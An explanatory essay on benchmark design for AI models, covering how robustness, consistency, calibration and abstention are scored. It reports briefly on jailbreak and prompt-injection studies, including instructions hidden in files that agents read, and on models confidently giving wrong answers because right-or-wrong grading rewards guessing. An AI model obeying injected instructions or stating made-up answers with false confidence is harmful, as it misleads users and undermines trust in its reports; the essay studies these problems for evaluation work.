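Accuracy explains 90% of the variation in robustness across all models but only 27% among the leaders. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more accurate of two randomly chosen models is also the more robust about 90% of the time in the full group and 67% of the time among the leaders. Two leading models with the same accuracy would differ in robustness by about five points on average, and a buyer could easily choose between them based on that difference.

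The example assumes that prediction errors are as large among leading models as among the rest. These errors may be smaller on an easy test where every leading model scores close to 100%. A builder can check by recalculating the correlation for the leading models alone, but a correlation based on a small group can be very misleading.

A correlation computed from only a few models can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety benchmarks for agents. Across their first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. It is safer to fit the relationship on all the models and publish the size of the prediction errors in points, so that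 readers can compare those errors with the gaps between the models they are considering.

### Capability and resistance to attack

Wang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a replication of the jailbreak results in *Safetywashing*. They measured capability with MMLU and the science test GPQA, and jailbreak resistance with 50 forbidden requests in three jailbreak templates. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 across 41 models (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). The negative correlation that *Safetywashing* reported in 2024 did not reappear, but capability was still a poor substitute for a jailbreak test. Models from different developers differed in jailbreak resistance even when their capability scores were similar.

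A dimension can be independent of accuracy and still overlap with another safety score. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. A suite that includes one might therefore gain less from adding the other. However, the estimate is based on 19 models and has a wide 95% interval, from 0.17 to 0.97.

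Capability also predicts resistance to prompt injection only weakly. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the files and other material that agents read during 40 computing tasks. The attack success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.28 between attack success rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Range restriction is unlikely to explain the weak correlation, because the models ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.4.

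It could partly explain why a public competition that tested only frontier models found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also found "minimal to no consistent correlation" between capability and robustness.

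Jailbreaks written by other language models provide contrary evidence. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that attack success falls rapidly once the target is more capable than the attacker. Robustness scores from a suite with a weak automated attacker could therefore closely follow capability, and a stronger attacker might change that result.

Models can also look robust because they are incompetent. In AgentHarm, a model that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

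Their benchmark also tests whether an ordinary safety score can replace a jailbreak score. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. On average, the jailbreak raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters gave unsafe responses about 21 percentage points more often under attack, while three of the five larger models gave them less often. Eight models are too few to show much about the effect of size, but a buyer who saw only the ordinary safety scores could not have known which models would get worse under attack.

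### What a high correlation leaves open

Even a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and robustness across many models describes only the models built so far. The developers of HELM's 30 models had not yet spent a year competing on its accuracy scores. Once a suite scores accuracy but not robustness, developers may focus on accuracy, and the correlation can stop holding. For example, if a developer trained a model heavily on questions in the benchmark's exact format, its accuracy might rise by ten points while its performance on reworded questions stayed the same, and a suite without reworded questions would record only the improvement.

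Correlations can also rise over time. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models before becoming almost indistinguishable from general capability. A builder who drops a dimension as redundant should therefore retest it periodically on new models, especially those with unusually large gains in accuracy.

Accuracy may correlate with one kind of robustness but not another. HELM Lite's builders had evidence that justified dropping tests of typos and similar small changes, but it didn't cover attacks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues likewise warn that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

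Correlation also ignores the absolute level of a score. If typos lowered every model's accuracy by exactly 30 points, accuracy with typos would correlate perfectly with accuracy without them. A robustness column would add nothing to the ranking, but a buyer would still need to know about the 30-point drop. On the film reviews that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, every model was 95% to 97% accurate, yet between 6% and 19% of the reviews, depending on the model, got more than one answer across the 24 versions. That inconsistency may be acceptable for counting opinions about a film, but not for deciding individual complaints.

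A builder can report a model's level of robustness without running the full set of altered questions. With 400 randomly chosen questions, the margin of error on a robustness score near 85% is about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal a 30-point loss, but it is too small to rank closely matched models.

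## Scoring consistency over repeated runs and reworded questions

A model's answer can change when a question is reworded, but also when the same question is repeated word for word. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one run may end in a correct answer and the next in a wrong one. A suite that runs each task once records only one of these results. To score consistency, a builder has to run each task several times and decide how to combine the results into a score.

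### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Pass@k and pass^k both follow from a model's success rate on each task. If a model solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it fails all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k and solves all k with probability p^k. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

The builder then averages each measure over all the tasks. Two invented models with 90% accuracy show how far apart the results can be.

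| Invented model | Accuracy | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic: solves every task nine times in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

The erratic model's pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The steady model has a success rate of either 1 or 0 on each task, so repeating the tasks doesn't change its score.

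These two models are the extremes for 90% accuracy. If runs are independent, any model with that accuracy has a pass^4 between 65.6% and 90%, depending on how concentrated its failures are in the same tasks. The range is 13% to 60% at 60% accuracy and 92.2% to 98% at 98% accuracy, so pass^4 is most informative for models of middling accuracy. Scores are comparable only at the same k, because the erratic model's pass^k falls from 65.6% at k = 4 to 43% at k = 8.

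### Humanity's First Exam

A builder can make the test stricter by requiring success on several related questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, does this with tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a family at least once, and family pass^4 measures whether it succeeds every time, across repeated runs and related prompts.

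The top five of the 18 models had single-run accuracy of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so models within two points of each other on accuracy differed by up to 12 points on this stricter measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

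How Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts affects what these figures mean. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media, built a pilot set of 500 prompts, and identified 23 abilities. They then wrote new seed prompts, each targeting one ability. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered each seed four times, and the seed stayed in only if at least one of those 20 answers was wrong. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising enough that a leading model's failure would look absurd. This produced 321 seeds, and the final benchmark covers 20 of the 23 abilities.

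Because of this filter, the benchmark can't measure how often models fail elementary tasks in general. Suppose a builder writes 1,000 easy questions. Every panel model has a 0.1% chance of error on each of 950 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 50, for an overall error rate of 1.1%. A question of the first kind passes the filter with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%, and one of the second kind with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. The filter therefore keeps about 19 of the first kind and 49 of the second. The panel models' error rate on those 68 questions is 14.5%, thirteen times their error rate on the full set.

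The filter can also inflate the scores of models that were not on the panel. Some seeds will have passed because a panel model made a mistake peculiar to it, and a later model may not make that mistake even if it makes just as many elsewhere. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark over six months. Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in May and June 2026, at the start of that period, so some of the progress may be an effect of the selection. Google's competition for new prompts, open until December 15, will repeat this kind of selection, since it invites everyday questions that current models get wrong.

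The benchmark remains useful as a collection of known weak spots, and a developer can use it to check whether a new model still has them. But a buyer can't infer from a family pass^4 of 92.4% that the model will mishandle one in thirteen everyday requests.

People are not perfectly consistent on easy questions either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered the same everyday reasoning prompts twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at only 0.60. Kelly and colleagues say most people can complete their tasks, which is a lower standard than completing them every time.

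### Princeton's reliability scores for agents

Humanity's First Exam uses single questions so that the results reflect the model and not its tools. Agents can be inconsistent in more ways, because two runs may reach the same result by different steps and at very different cost. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton developed a framework that divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

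| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions and use of resources over repeated runs | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models scored near the maximum on the first two; rewording separated them |
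| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | Calibration improved in recent models; separation improved on one benchmark but not on the other |
| Safety | How often agents broke set constraints, and how badly | Recent models broke them much less often; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times in its original form. They also tested five rewordings of each instruction, changed the formats of the tools' data, and made tools fail with a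 probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. The τ-bench trend is somewhat uncertain because, with only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

Later figures for GPT-5.5 on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) website show the same unevenness. On one benchmark, the model had 62.8% accuracy, a consistency score of 0.61 and a robustness score of 0.95. On another, the figures were 79.5%, 0.84 and 0.97. A buyer who saw only the overall reliability scores, 0.79 and 0.89, would not know that robustness was much stronger than consistency.

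### An agent that always fails

The outcome part of Princeton's consistency score has a peculiar property. For a task with success rate p, the formula is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance of the outcomes by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. They then average these scores over all the tasks.

| Success rate on a task | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
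|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 × 1 − 1)² | 1 |
| 0.9 | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | (2 × 0.5 − 1)² | 0 |
| 0 | (2 × 0 − 1)² | 1 |

An agent that fails every task on every run scores as fully consistent, as does one that always succeeds. This is deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, and predictable failures are easier to plan around. But the score only makes sense next to accuracy, and a consistency score of 1.00 on its own could badly mislead a reader.

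A model that grades other models' answers can also be consistent without being reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models grade each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's grades agreed less well with those of human raters. On mathematics, its grades had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.026).

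The formula can also penalise progress. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Consider two more invented agents:

| Invented agent | Always solves | Solves half the time | Never solves | Outcome consistency | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% of tasks | 10% | 60% | 0.90 | 30.6% |
| Large | 60% of tasks | 30% | 10% | 0.70 | 61.9% |

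The small agent is more consistent by the formula, but the large one succeeds on every run for twice as many tasks. This bears on one of Princeton's more surprising findings, that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* attributes the pattern to larger models having more ways to solve a task. That may well be true, but some of the difference could also come from small models reliably failing hard tasks. Publishing pass^k for the same runs would help separate the two explanations.

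*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software failures, running two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method, but cut the share solved in only some runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. Two models on one kind of task can't overturn Princeton's results, but they show that a more capable model is sometimes much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model with perfect accuracy would automatically be consistent, and argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks.

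A pass^k score, conversely, can hide partial success. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four gets the same zero on a task as one that never succeeds, although the first needs steadier execution and the second needs new abilities. Publishing accuracy, pass@k and pass^k together lets readers tell these cases apart.

### Reliability without attacks

Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to "natural variation and incidental faults" and do not evaluate adversarial attacks. They also leave out broader questions, such as whether an agent shares its users' values.

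The exclusion covers all four dimensions. A robustness score of 0.95 means that accuracy held up when tools failed, data formats changed or someone reworded an instruction without adversarial intent. One τ-bench safety check tests resistance to attempts to get around airline policy, but these attempts are part of ordinary customer-service tasks, and nobody searches for a wording that works.

Engineers who study reliability in other fields may define it differently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, evidence, and a statement of the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, including expected adversarial conditions. A shopping assistant that works perfectly until a web page redirects it would be unreliable by their definition if its developer expected it to read untrusted pages, but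 the redirection would not count against it under Princeton's definition.

Kelly and colleagues use "reliable" in a third sense, to mean consistently producing correct outputs. An agent that always fails would have perfect outcome consistency by Princeton's measure and the lowest possible score on Humanity's First Exam. A suite that uses the word therefore needs to define it next to the score.

### Choosing the number of runs

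A benchmark builder needs more than one run even to compare average accuracy if the agents' scores vary widely between runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the Codex agent running on Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases in three passes. A second agent on the same model solved between 66% and 71%, so a comparison based on a single pass could have put either agent first.

Measuring pass^k directly takes at least k runs of each task. With more than k runs, the builder can use every possible set of k. If a model solves a task c times in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Four successes in five runs give an estimated pass^4 of 1/5, or 20%, because only one of the five possible sets of four runs contains no failure. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.8⁴,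 or 41%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

Small numbers of runs distort Princeton's formula too. A task that an agent truly solves half the time should have an outcome consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its score averages 0.2. Scores from suites that use different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable.

Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A model that fails a task 10% of the time will succeed in all of five independent runs 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on a task is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 consecutive successes. A general suite won't run every task that many times, so evaluators can use its consistency score to identify erratic models, but not to certify a model for work where one failure in a thousand is serious.

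### Choosing the settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, but some variation remained because of rounding differences and changing loads on the developers' servers. Users can't adjust the temperature of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, so those ran at their default settings. The two kinds of model were therefore compared at different levels of randomness.

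Testing at a temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they will be in use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, in which case their figures could overestimate its reliability. Low consistency may not be a fault in a brainstorming assistant, which is meant to give varied ideas. The most useful setting to test is the one customers will get, even if the scores vary more between runs.

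The software around the model also affects results. ShellBench, a test of everyday personal tasks such as managing a calendar and paying bills, runs each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first but passed all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the software environment Pi but trailed it in another, Claude Code. A suite that uses only one environment should name it beside the score.

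### Choosing the rewordings

A rewording tests consistency only if the correct answer stays the same, and some questions make that difficult. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, used a language model to produce up to ten versions of each of its 236 questions. The comparison left out 14 questions that had no acceptable rewording. For two others, the model failed repeatedly, so the researchers used a fixed rule that swapped capitalised words joined by "and". Exact wording matters most in the questions that drop out, so they are not a random sample. The builder should publish how many questions dropped out and have people check a sample of the remaining versions.

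The metric for rewording also needs to be chosen carefully. Princeton's metric divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks in each form but only 50 in both. It scores 1, although rewording changed the outcome on 40 tasks. Family pass^4 would count those 40 tasks as failures because it requires success on every prompt in the family.

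Even the 40 changes would not all be due to the wording. If an agent solves each task 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A builder can estimate the effect of rewording by also rerunning the original prompts and measuring how much more often the outcome changes when the prompts are reworded.

### What repetition costs

Repeated runs cost little for multiple-choice questions but a lot for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that average price, running each of Princeton's 191 tasks once on 15 models would cost about $5,300, and five times about $26,000. Running five rewordings of each task once would add about $26,000. These estimates are rough because prices differ widely between models and a hard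 task can use many times the tokens of an easy one.

Rewording questions also multiplies the grading work. In *The LALA Benchmark*, rewording 222 questions produced 2,131 prompts per model, or nearly ten answers to grade for every original question. Two automated judges scored all the resulting answers, while people graded only the answers to the original wording.

If a builder needs only pass^4, the evaluator can stop running a task as soon as the model fails it once. A model that succeeds half the time on a task then needs an average of 1.9 runs instead of four, and one that succeeds nine times in ten needs 3.4, so stopping early saves the fewest runs on the most dependable models. The suite also can't report pass@4 from these runs, because a model that fails its first attempt isn't run again.

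## Scoring confidence, wrong answers and abstention

Accuracy and pass^k both score a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. The difference matters to a customer asking whether a shop is open on a holiday, because a wrong answer can lead her to make a wasted trip, while "I don't know" leads her to check the shop's website. A suite can capture this difference by penalising wrong answers. It can also measure whether a model's confidence shows which of its answers to trust.

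### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model with probability p of answering a question correctly has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above 0. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays at random will be wrong about 364 times in 365, but over 3,650 questions it will score about ten points more than a model that abstains.

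Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why models keep making confident false statements. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

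They separately explain how such errors arise. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a large collection, but it can't infer a fact like a birthday from patterns. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. *Innovation* (2026) extends this theory with a framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. These results have little bearing on how a suite should grade answers.

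To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so saying "I don't know" could score lower than making something up. Ten benchmarks can't show how the whole field grades, but Google and OpenAI had both published scores on several of them.

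This kind of grading can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised, peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

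The proof is hard to dispute, but it covers only scores. The further claim that these scores cause hallucinations to persist depends on how closely developers follow public benchmarks when they train models. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which can penalise wrong answers in its own training regardless of how leaderboards score them.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering is

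p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the builder wants models to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points, and 90% needs 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Right-or-wrong grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

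Two invented models answering the same 100 questions show the effect of a 75% threshold.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Plain score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| Answers selectively | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 57 − 9 = 48 |

The first model scores 13 points higher than the second under plain grading, but 68 points lower under the penalty. Under the penalty, it would also score lower than a model that never answered, which would score 0.

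The size of the penalty for wrong answers determines which model scores higher. If both models know the same things, the first correctly answered 13 of the 40 questions that the second skipped, or 32.5%. Attempting those questions raises its score only if the threshold is below 32.5%. At 32.5%, the two models' scores are equal. Someone looking for ideas for a crossword clue might reasonably prefer the first model, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not.

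A general suite has users of both kinds. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing a made-up acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". The threshold may still be arbitrary, but every model is told what it is, as students are in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. The rule can also give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. With 75% credit for abstaining, the invented models score 70 and 87, and the selective one is still ahead.

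They tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the precaution reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions offered 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, the precaution raised every model's score.

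It also raised scores when abstaining earned no credit, but in that case the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy. With the scoring rule included in the questions, GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini on accuracy, which suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower score under plain grading came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

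All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the researchers converted the results to the equivalent penalties, every model without the precaution scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which is worse than never answering. Telling a model the scoring rule helps little if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of overconfidence is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

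Consider two more invented models that each get six of ten questions right.

| Invented model | Confidence and results | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 90% on five answers, four of them right; 60% on the other five, two of them right | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Uniform | 60% on all ten answers, six of them right | 0 | 0.24 |

The varied model has a gap of 0.1 in its first group and 0.2 in its second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one. The squared differences add up to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225 per answer.

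The uniform model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Although the varied model is overconfident, a user who relied only on the answers it gave with 90% confidence would be right four times in five. The Brier score favours the varied model because it also rewards separating likely successes from likely failures. The Princeton reliability scores for agents also measure that separation on its own.

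The Brier score also has the useful property that a model can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If its true chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p.

A benchmark that scores calibration still needs a penalty for wrong answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers every question falsely, each time with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero. Users who ignore the confidence figures would get a false answer every time.

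### Where the confidence figure comes from

An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can use the probability of the model's chosen answer as its confidence, but the result depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. Suppose a model facing a four-option question gives the letter B a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters a total of 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to words such as "The", which might begin an explanation. The model's confidence in B is 30% if the evaluator counts all tokens and 75% if the evaluator counts only the four letters (0.30 ÷ 0.40).

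In their May 2026 audit of small open models, Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt version. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, about as much as the varied model's calibration error in the example above, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on film reviews, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with the letters-only method. Researchers commonly report both versions under the same name, so a reader can't compare two published figures without knowing which method produced each one.

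HELM Lite dropped calibration because of hidden token probabilities. When a model's probabilities are hidden, the evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence. The model generates this statement like any other text, and it may not match the probabilities behind the original answer.

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with confidence calculated from token probabilities in five models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't remove the overconfidence. On easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better.

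Measuring confidence by token probabilities or by the model's stated confidence can change a ranking. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B had the second-lowest calibration error of the five models with token probabilities (0.125), but the second-highest with stated confidence (0.707).

Stated confidence also fails when the reply contains no usable number. With one prompt version, the evaluators could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about film reviews, though other versions often worked well. Dropping the unusable replies and averaging over all prompt versions would hide this failure, so a suite should publish the share of usable replies next to the calibration score.

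These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The audit cites earlier work in which larger models sometimes stated useful confidence figures, so the gap may be smaller among leading models. Token probabilities can also be less reliable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after further training.

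A suite that scores abstention avoids both problems, because the evaluator only has to see whether the model answered and whether it was right.

### How AA-Omniscience penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, is a working example. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models get no search tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty, so the rubric is not open.

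A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty as not attempted. A correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −1, and anything else 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above 50%.

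Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of answers that weren't fully correct. The rate is easy to misread because the denominator excludes correct answers. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't get fully right.

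At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate of 81% pushed its net score below zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but finished ahead of GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

The low scores exposed a weakness in the scale. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, though every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third.

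The current version, with 3,000 questions, keeps the one-point penalty but drops questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is therefore the better choice for a buyer whose confidence threshold is below roughly one third, and Carbon is better for a buyer with a higher threshold.

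### How abstention counts in the wider index

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. The next table compares this weighting with the net score for the two models from the penalty example and a model that never answers.

| Invented model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Index points out of 15 |
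|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 100% | 7.0 |
| Answers selectively | 54 | 7% | 10.4 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

The selective model scores clearly higher on the index, but the silent model still gets a third of the available points. A model that knows little can have a very low hallucination rate. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

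Using the hallucination rate as a separate component can also lower a model's total when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered, which is close to Fable 5.1's result. It earns 8.36 index points. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, its accuracy rises, but its errors become a larger share of the questions it didn't get right (22 of 31 instead of 22 of 32), and its total falls to 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a correct answer should never lower a score. Under the net score, the same answer would add a full point.

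### Whether models now abstain more

The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, and by November Gemini 4 Argon had reached 4%. But the lowest rate tends to fall as more models are added to the list, so it is a poor guide to what most developers are doing. The trend is less consistent when comparing models from the same developer.

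| Developer | Earlier model and hallucination rate | Later model and hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 50% (April 2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 81% (November 2025) | GPT-5.5, 86% (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 36% (April 2026) | Claude Opus 5, about 62% (August 2026) |

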